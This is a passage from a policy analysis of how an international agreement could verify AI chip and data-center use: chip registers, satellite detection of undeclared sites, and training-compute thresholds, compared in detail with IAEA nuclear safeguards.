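Nvidia already sells a simpler version called Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. Customers install software that sends information about their chips to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says it works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with later ones. Only the generations after Hopper can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. When Nvidia first released the tool, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

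On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but it has not given a starting date or named a penalty for ignoring the requirement. It also plans physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is probably no more than about 1% of the world's computing stock.

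### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act, the main American proposal on chip location, was close to becoming law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips have been diverted to countries such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

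The act would not necessarily make chips report their location. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to meet it. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can prepare. This objection is sound, but the department could still require surprise visits in its rules.

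The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it announced its own software requirement two weeks later.

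Other rules control the sale of chips more than where they go afterwards. Since 19 November the United States has required licences to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping such chips since July 2025. These rules create records of lawful transfers, but an international register would also have to include chips that never leave the United States.

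### The chips already sold

Existing chips are the hardest part of any register because inspectors depend on owners to declare them, whereas new chips can be tracked from the factory. As with South Africa's first nuclear inventory, anything left out of the opening count will not show up as missing later.

Even small omissions from the opening declarations would matter. If the declarations covered 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, about 200,000 would be undeclared, enough to fill 20 data centers with 10,000 each. Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them, since doing so could expose their suppliers. An amnesty might persuade some of them, and it would be compatible with an agreement about AI development, which depends more on knowing where the chips are than on how they got there.

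New technical safeguards would miss many of these chips. Manufacturers can build secure location reporting into future models, but someone would have to find each older chip and attach a separate device to it. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It apparently would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner.

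Inspectors could still test the declarations against production history, as they did at Pelindaba. TSMC knows how many chips it made, and each chip model uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so the memory makers' sales give a separate check on the total. Server makers have serial numbers, and customs offices have import records. If these sources agreed on how many chips exist, inspectors would know how many were undeclared, even if they could not locate them. The estimate would be weaker for broken or scrapped chips, unless their owners had kept proof.

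Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures governments need to start early. If every new chip went straight into a register, the untracked stock would stop growing and become a smaller share of the total. The danger it poses would shrink more slowly than its share because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time.

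## Finding undeclared data centers, and the case for tracking chips instead

With a good register, inspectors would know how many chips were missing, but they would still have to find the buildings holding them. Researchers have used public sources to locate and measure dozens of large AI data centers. Their work shows roughly what outsiders can see when the owner is not trying to hide.

### What a large data center looks like from outside

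Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 100,000 H100s has to get rid of about 100 megawatts (MW) of heat, roughly the power that Iraq's separators at Tarmiya would have needed. Most modern AI data centers therefore have cooling equipment outside, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its guide to how it surveys these sites, describes the units as rectangular boxes with fans on top. Analysts also look for rows of backup generators, usually diesel, and for a substation. In the United States a substation is typically an open grey slab covered in electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but rarely has all three.

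Construction is even harder to miss. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took a few thousand workers and about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Analysts can follow land clearing and roofing in free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, whose pixels are ten metres wide. They need commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

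Builders also leave paperwork. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need an air quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators, the building plans and the owner's name. Many local governments in the United States put these documents online, but practice varies widely in other countries.

Satellite images can expose false claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. An earlier image, taken five months before the developer announced the project, shows fenced construction yards on the site that could have been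 for almost any kind of project.

The same report describes how photographs helped expose a violation at the AI company xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but in April 2025 photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The photographers already knew where the data center was, but inspectors looking for an undeclared site would not know where to fly.

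### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power in two steps. The first uses the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers and their networks can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch's analysts estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, which they have compared with the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

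Few buildings can be checked this neatly. The product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Errors have been smaller in practice. When Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. This test is not fully independent, because the analysts had used the comparison figures to adjust the model. They also make larger errors when they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

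The second step is to estimate a data center's computing capacity from its power, which requires knowing about the chips inside. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that outsiders can't easily learn the type or number of chips from satellite images. Epoch usually infers the type from the chips the owner is thought to have bought recently.

An inspector who assumed the wrong chips could misjudge a site's computing power by a factor of 2.5, even with a perfect estimate of its electrical power. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. A 10 MW building could therefore hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at the first site's efficiency but fewer than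 5,000 at the second's. A state relying on less efficient chips would also need a larger and more conspicuous site for the same computing power.

### A survey of sites nobody is hiding

In late November 2026 the survey covered 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that its listed sites held 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Coverage had reached 44%, across 86 sites, by mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's November 2025 figure of 15%.

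An inspector would not count the other 55% as hidden. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, so much of the rest is probably in smaller or older data centers, or in countries Epoch has barely examined.

The survey would be much less complete if owners wanted to avoid it. Epoch finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, and uses satellite images mainly to locate and measure them. For example, its analysts read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in Ohio and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.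 The Huawei entry shows that the method works in China too, but the analysts also had company disclosures there.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers without such leads, and lists commercial images starting at about $15 per square kilometre. At that price, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million, and images sharp enough to show individual fans would presumably cost more. A government with its own satellites would not pay these prices and could begin with land near power lines and roads, but its analysts would still have to recognise an unannounced site.

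### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that level, the cooling equipment soon starts to look like that of ordinary buildings, as the table shows.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Groups of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building |
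| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units like those on many shops and offices; the computers fit in a 12-metre container |

The argument for 10 MW rests partly on how much cooling equipment a data center has relative to its size. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a cluster of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Engineers also find this kind of equipment economical only above 5 to 10 MW.

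The claim that satellites are reliable above 10 MW comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A program that caught half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten give the success rate for the larger sites but not how many there were. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. If inspectors screened a million buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false leads to check.

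The 10 MW estimate may be too optimistic even for sites in plain view. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, which probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. It also warns that its survey may miss many sites below 100 MW. For now, 10 MW is a reasonable estimate of the size at which analysts can usually recognise a data center in an image they already have, but they are much less certain to find one that size in a national search.

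Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they caution that a state trying to hide a site could weaken most of these signs. They conclude that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Other detection methods are of limited help. A data center draws nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, which stands out in a utility's records, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 MW. Inspectors would also need the utility to share its records, which a cheating state could prevent. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to enter the country's airspace. Sensors that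 detect vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't search a region. Nuclear inspectors have the same limitation, because the IAEA's Board has never approved wide-area sampling.

How much the gap matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Several proposals would limit the arithmetic operations used to train one AI model, and the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set ceilings between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that developers often use for training. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest ceiling in a day and a half and the highest in about four years. Even 1,000 H100s would pass the lowest ceiling in two weeks, and satellites would probably miss a site of that size. The proposal with the lowest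 ceiling, which Scher published with other colleagues in 2025, would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a rule that nobody could enforce by looking for buildings.

### Chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They think a state could probably hide that many "if they have the chips to begin with". Twenty such sites would hold as many chips as one site of 100,000.

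Those sites would be useful for a large training run only if they could work together. In ordinary training, groups of chips process different data and frequently combine the resulting corrections to the model, which takes fast connections. By 2024, Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centers over its own high-speed network. Researchers have since reduced how much data the sites must exchange. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 398*, described work by Google DeepMind that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart expected some loss of efficiency but thought a state determined to break an agreement could afford to pay, say, 30% more for its training run.

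Spreading out has a drawback they do not discuss, because every extra site is another chance to get caught. Suppose a state has only a 5% chance of keeping one site of 100,000 chips secret. If it splits the chips among 20 sites, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each one, the chance that all 20 stay hidden is 12%, which is only slightly better for the state. If inspectors have only a 2% chance of finding each site, it rises to 67%. Splitting helps the state in this example as long as the chance of finding each small site is below about 14%. The calculation treats each discovery as independent, but one discovery could lead inspectors to the rest through shared suppliers or staff, and a disguise that worked at one site might work at all of them.

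Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement would restrict. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every medium or large data center would spend most of their time in buildings with no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. This is a good reason to use a chip register to choose which sites to inspect. But sensitive sites would still be a problem, because some governments may install AI chips in military buildings, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise against installing them there.

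Scher and Thiergart's last argument is that inspectors could monitor every factory able to make advanced AI chips, because there are fewer than 20, whereas hundreds or thousands of data centers might hold the chips. They still think an agreement would benefit from both methods, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable when a state is cheating.

Koopmanschap and Barten see a similar difficulty but draw a different lesson. They compare how much harder three tasks become as the computing power needed for a violation falls: monitoring registered chips, registering new ones, and finding hidden sites. Inspectors handle chips one at a time in the first two tasks, so a lower threshold takes more work but remains possible to enforce. Finding hidden sites fails first, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more of those to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that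 this task determines whether verification succeeds, since otherwise inspectors monitor only the chips that states choose to show them. They do not think most research should go into it, however, because progress may be easier on the other two.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if every new chip went into a register, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. After that, a hidden site could contain only older chips. On this view, tracking covers chips made after the agreement begins, and searching for buildings covers whatever states left out of their first declarations.

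That holds only if the register accounts for every chip. Suppose factories made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and 1% were diverted during shipping or through false records. Cheats would gain 100,000 a year, enough for 20 sites of the size that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide. Smugglers already seem to be moving hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents despite American export controls, although a system that followed each chip from the factory should do better. Inspectors would probably need to keep looking for hidden sites for as long as the agreement lasted, though less urgently if the chip accounts kept balancing.

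### How many chips could be hidden

Even imperfect chip accounts limit what a state could hide, since a secret site can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for:

Largest possible hidden site = chips in existence − chips traced to known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch's ownership figures, in which about 4.5 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents have no named owner. They expect that further work could trace all but roughly a million of these.

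A limit of one million H100-equivalents is loose, because the accounts alone would allow a secret site nearly as big as Colossus 2. That site is among the largest known data centers and holds about 1.1 million. Satellites make a secret site of that size very unlikely, because it would need around a gigawatt of power. The two methods work better together. If satellites could find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a state that held all one million missing H100-equivalents would have to spread them over at least 100 sites. If it could conceal sites of 100,000, it would need only ten.

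Investigators relying on chip accounts alone would have to trace 99.5% of the world's stock to rule out a single hidden site of 100,000 chips, and 99.95% to rule out one of 10,000. They would have to trace an even larger share to rule out a violation spread over many sites, because the limit on untraced chips would then apply to the sites' combined total. With good import records, they could set a much tighter limit for a single country, since most of the missing chips would be elsewhere.

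The calculation assumes that a chip with a known owner is not in a secret site. But a company can own chips openly and keep some of them in an unlisted building, and a government could order it to do so. Better tracing of owners would not fix this. Epoch has matched only 45% of the world's computing capacity to particular buildings, so if inspectors counted only those chips as accounted for, more than half the world's stock would remain. A useful limit therefore requires serial numbers and site visits as well as sales records.

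### Informants and intelligence services

People who work on a secret site can reveal what is inside, which a photograph of the roof can't show. Scher and Thiergart describe whistleblower programmes and interviews as "likely to be effective" and say they have strong precedent. They also suggest tracking where leading AI researchers work, though this would raise concerns about privacy and national sovereignty. They say it is unclear how well these methods would work if dangerous AI no longer took much computing power.

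Informants have a mixed record in nuclear cases. A defector helped inspectors understand Iraq's electromagnetic separators in 1991, Hussein Kamel's departure led to the documents on the crash programme, and an exile group made Natanz public. But the IAEA had no hard information about Iraq's programme before the war, even though Davis and Kay estimated that it employed about 27,000 people. Most of those workers probably did not know the project's overall purpose, and those who did would have taken a great risk by talking.

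Nobody can yet test how well whistleblowing would expose undeclared data centers, because no international agreement requires states to declare their data centers. The largest sites need thousands of builders, some of whom might talk. Small sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so informants are likely to be scarcest at the sites that satellites are also worst at finding. A technician might not realise anything was wrong, since work in a hidden data center could look exactly like work in a registered one. A researcher who knew what the chips were training would be a better source.

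Intelligence services have found secret sites without a public tip, as they did at Fordow, but they largely missed Iraq's electromagnetic programme. Their record on AI chips is hard to judge from outside, although American officials seem to have raised their estimate of smuggling to China considerably since July 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information how small a site the agencies could detect. An agency that found a secret site might also keep the finding to itself, as some governments did with what they knew about Iraq's centrifuge purchases.

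## Where chips resemble nuclear material and where they do not

Proposals to track AI chips borrow much of their method from nuclear safeguards. Chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways and much harder in others. Each difference affects a different part of an inspector's work, so the two should be compared one property at a time.

### Producing, counting and owning

The advantage of chips over nuclear material, for tracking, is greatest at the production stage. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of a single process that probably only two or three plants can run. (Their paper is a draft treaty with commentary, from a research institute that wants governments to postpone AI much smarter than humans.) Nuclear inspectors have always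 had more production routes to watch. Iraq, for example, bought uranium abroad, extracted more from phosphate ore and tried at least five ways of enriching it.

The main exception is China, whose industry produces some notable AI chips and could supply data centers without any chip crossing a border. Taiwan's unusual legal position is less of an obstacle than it looks, because Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States even though it is outside the NPT. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

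Chips are also easier to count than bulk nuclear material, because they are separate items, like fuel assemblies. But most proposed agreements would limit the computing that chips do, which has to be measured, like bulk material. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating it with power meters and other sensors, then checking that the operator's declared work accounts for the total. Such estimates have a margin of error, so inspectors could not always tell whether a discrepancy was a measurement error or undeclared work. They face the same problem with nuclear material unaccounted for (MUF).

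Suppose the sensors at a site with a million H100-equivalents measured its computing with a standard deviation of 1%. Under the 3.3σ rule used for nuclear material, inspectors could reliably detect a diversion only if it used the computing of at least 33,000 H100s. That is more than three times the size at which satellites can usually recognise a separate data center. A cheater might therefore do better to hide forbidden work inside a large declared site than to build a secret one.

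On ownership, the nuclear comparison works for data centers but not for home computers. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, whereas millions of people own graphics chips that can run AI software. Most of those people own too few chips to matter for large training runs. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many, which is one reason the draft treaty exempts smaller groups of chips. The comparison's value therefore depends on whether dangerous training continues to need a data center.

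### Traces, remote use and secrets

Chips leave no residue comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors collect with swipes. They draw power and give off heat only while they run. Iraq stripped Tarmiya before inspectors arrived, but swipes still exposed it. If a state emptied a secret data center, inspectors would find a building with a large power supply and nothing to show what the chips had computed. This is the most damaging difference, because the Additional Protocol depends heavily on sampling particles that a day's cleaning cannot remove.

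Inspectors could still test whether an operator's records are consistent, much as they compared North Korea's plutonium with its waste. The operator would declare how it trained a model and provide the data, the code and some intermediate versions. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen segments of the training on chips they trusted and see whether they got nearly the same result. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results it never computed, so the method would need further tests. It also works only for declared training, because a secret run would not appear in the records.

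The comparison also fails for remote use. A state has to move uranium to divert it, which is why seals and cameras are useful, but somebody on another continent can misuse a chip that never leaves its rack. Iraq came close to this when it secretly irradiated its own material in a reactor under inspection, although its scientists still had to carry the material in and out. Continuity of knowledge about a chip's location therefore does not show how it is being used. Remote access does make one part of the job easier, because governments could move chips into monitored buildings and the owners could still use them by logging in from elsewhere, as cloud customers already do.

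Inspectors checking how AI chips are used would have to get close to some of the most valuable secrets that companies and governments hold. The files on a chip may include a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Nuclear inspectors can let a plant cover a control panel that they don't need to see, but AI inspectors may need to test the secret information itself.

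One possible solution is Confidential Computing, a security feature in some recent chips that could let inspectors' software examine a model and report only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. The feature is not yet secure enough to rely on against a government. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

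Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centers, and a separate data center that both sides had checked and could use for confidential tests. The estimate is fairly robust in that it assumes developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly and armies use AI for secret work. But it depends on an engineering effort that might fail or never start. Secrecy is therefore a serious but probably temporary obstacle.

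### A significant quantity for chips

For chips, the equivalent of a nuclear significant quantity would be the number that could complete a forbidden training run before inspectors noticed. Suppose the run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, towards the upper end of the ceilings that various proposals have set, and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Suppose also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, almost exactly the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice.

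Chips needed = operations ÷ (speed × share achieved × seconds)

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

That is about 0.7% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, so inspectors would have to locate more than 99.3% of all chips to rule out one significant quantity. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is 0.1% of what a large reprocessing plant separates in a year, and inspectors there have to measure solutions and powders. On these figures, the chip inspector has the easier job. Epoch's central estimate of the chips smuggled to China would amount to between four and five significant quantities if one user could bring them together.

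The number of chips needed is sensitive to every input. Training at 8-bit precision roughly doubles the speed and halves the number to about 72,000. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would reduce the original number to about 290. A state with fewer chips can also train for longer. With 40,000 chips, it could complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, whereas a state with 4 kg of plutonium cannot make up the shortfall by waiting. A chip threshold is therefore meaningful only together with a time limit and a ceiling on training operations.

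The larger problem is that the number shrinks as researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That study estimated that the operations required halve about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or an annual gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The table applies those rates to the starting figure of 145,000.

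| Years from now | Slow progress (1.8 times a year) | Central rate (3 times a year) | Fast progress (5.3 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 48,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 44,000 | 16,000 | 5,200 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 5,400 | 980 |
| 5 | 7,400 | 600 | 35 |

The significant quantity falls below 10,000 chips in about two and a half years at the central rate, four and a half years at the slow rate, and 19 months at the fast rate. After that, a state could carry out the run in a building that satellites would probably miss. The decline will probably be uneven, because Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, saved as much computing as about two years of ordinary progress. Their data end in 2023, so this range of rates may not describe today's methods well.

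The IAEA's figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 have stayed fixed, so nuclear inspectors have no comparable problem. Critics who call the plutonium figure too high point to the Nagasaki bomb, which used about a quarter less. At a threefold decline per year, the chip figure falls by about a quarter every three months.

Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably cannot indefinitely prevent the spread of a fixed level of capability. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will spread later. Scher and colleagues want to stop the significant quantity from falling. Article VIII of their draft would restrict research that makes training cheaper, spreads it over unmonitored sites or produces more efficient chips. Inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as hardware. In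 the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview, but acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some alternative approaches unnoticed.

### Ageing and warning time

Chips wear out and become obsolete within years, whereas plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. Inspectors still could not simply wait for unregistered chips to fail, because algorithms may improve faster than the chips wear out. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s, about 0.7 of a significant quantity, and a fifth of the survivors fail each year. After three years, 51,200 still work. If training has become three times more efficient each year, those survivors amount to nearly ten significant quantities. Ageing helps inspectors only if chips fail faster than algorithms improve, or if governments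 manage to slow algorithmic progress.

Replacement is more useful, because manufacturers can build better security into each new generation of chips. The draft treaty closes a loophole by counting broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

Chips resemble nuclear material in warning time if the training run is secret, but not if it is open. A 100-day run is only slightly longer than the IAEA's conversion time for plutonium in irradiated fuel. The draft treaty would have states update their chip registers every 90 days. A state that started a run the day after an update would have only about ten days left when the next update was due, so inspectors would need to check more often than every 90 days.

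A state could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. A site as large as Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could finish the same run in about 13 days. Iraq's plan to seize its declared fuel would have taken months, mostly because building the weapon was difficult. Inspectors eventually shipped Iraq's fuel out of the country, but nobody could be sure of recovering every copy of a trained model, because it is a file.

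Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain, which they think could extend the warning time to a decade or more. They decided against it because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of current AI.

### Whether training size measures danger

All these figures assume that a model becomes more dangerous as its developer uses more operations to train it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. The number of operations serves as a substitute because inspectors can estimate it in advance, while a government can still stop the run.

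Falling training costs are one objection. Another is that developers can improve a finished model by having it do more computing on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover. Small models may also be dangerous in narrow military uses, and some harm needs no new training. By the draft's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025 and had openly released many of them. The draft would limit further training of these models to 10²³ operations, but its commentary acknowledges that governments could not stop people from using them. Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear whether an advanced model must run at large scale to do harm.

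Training limits still have some use despite these objections. More computing has been the main source of recent advances, according to the draft's commentary, and the largest training runs still take thousands of chips. A limit could plausibly delay systems more capable than today's if governments kept lowering it. It would do little about models that already exist, however well chips were tracked. The nuclear figures rest on a much firmer link between material and capability, because a weapon of a given design needs roughly the same amount of plutonium wherever and whenever a state builds it.

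### From correct and complete to four checks

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and expanded it into four checks:

- Operators did the computing they declared.
- The declared computing complied with the rules.
- Declared data centers did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has an undeclared data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for a violation.

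The first check corresponds to correctness, and the last two split completeness into two parts because a chip can be misused without being moved. The second check has no close equivalent in the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness. A state without nuclear weapons may legally hold plutonium if it declares the material truthfully and keeps it under safeguards, but a company could describe a training run truthfully and still have broken the limit.

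A cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest, so strengthening the other three adds little. Some agreements would not need all four. If governments capped only the number of chips each country could own, inspectors would need only the last check. They would not have to look for secret workloads, because the cap would apply whatever the chips were doing. However, it would restrict medical research as much as dangerous training.

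### Counterparts to the Additional Protocol

Most of the Additional Protocol's provisions on declarations and access have a plausible counterpart for chips. Its provisions on sampling do not.

| Additional Protocol | Counterpart for chips | Workable? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring mines and ore plants | Monitoring chip and memory factories | Yes, and there are fewer places to watch |
| Describing every building on a nuclear site | Registering data centers, with chip types, serial numbers and network links | Yes, if some authority can demand it |
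| Reporting equipment manufacture and exports | Reporting transfers of chips and chip-making machines | Yes, for known suppliers |
| Complementary access | Inspections of suspected sites at short notice | Yes in principle, but the state has to consent |
| Managed access to protect secrets | Tests that report only a pass or a fail | Not yet secure enough |
| Declaring research without nuclear material | Reports on AI research and interviews with researchers | Weakly, because research can be small and hard to see |
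| Swipe samples | None | No |
| Wide-area sampling | None; satellites can find only large sites | No |

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and discusses three in detail. Krawec rated an AI version of the agency's open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build a similar system for AI without anyone's permission. She rated the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium, because it depends on their goodwill, and that of a full inventory of the hardware in each data center as low, because no international body can require one.

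Those ratings mostly reflect how easily someone could start, and an inspector would want nearly the reverse order. Physical inventories are the foundation of nuclear accounting. Open sources helped expose Natanz but gave almost no sign of Iraq's electromagnetic separators. A public database would be a cheap and sensible first step, but on its own it would do little to expose a data center that a government was determined to hide.

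The draft treaty would create the missing authority. Within 120 days, states would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register them (Article V). They would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them (Article VI). At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of training segments to check what the chips were doing (Article VII). If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, which is stricter than anything in the Additional Protocol.

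Under Article X of the draft, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal decision. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This would make it harder to empty the site before inspectors enter, as Iraq did at Abu Gharaib, but it would not stop an operator from erasing files, which takes far less than a day. The draft also allows only 20 such inspections a year in any one country, too few if a satellite search produced thousands of false leads.

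The decision procedure is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, even though each wants to check the other most. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even that stronger right went unused in the convention's first 25 years, much as the IAEA avoided special inspections before 1993.

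No such agreement on chips exists, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one was missing. The American Chip Security Act would create some of the location records that a register needs. But its purpose is to keep chips away from China, and a treaty would need China to accept inspectors and trust the same records.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

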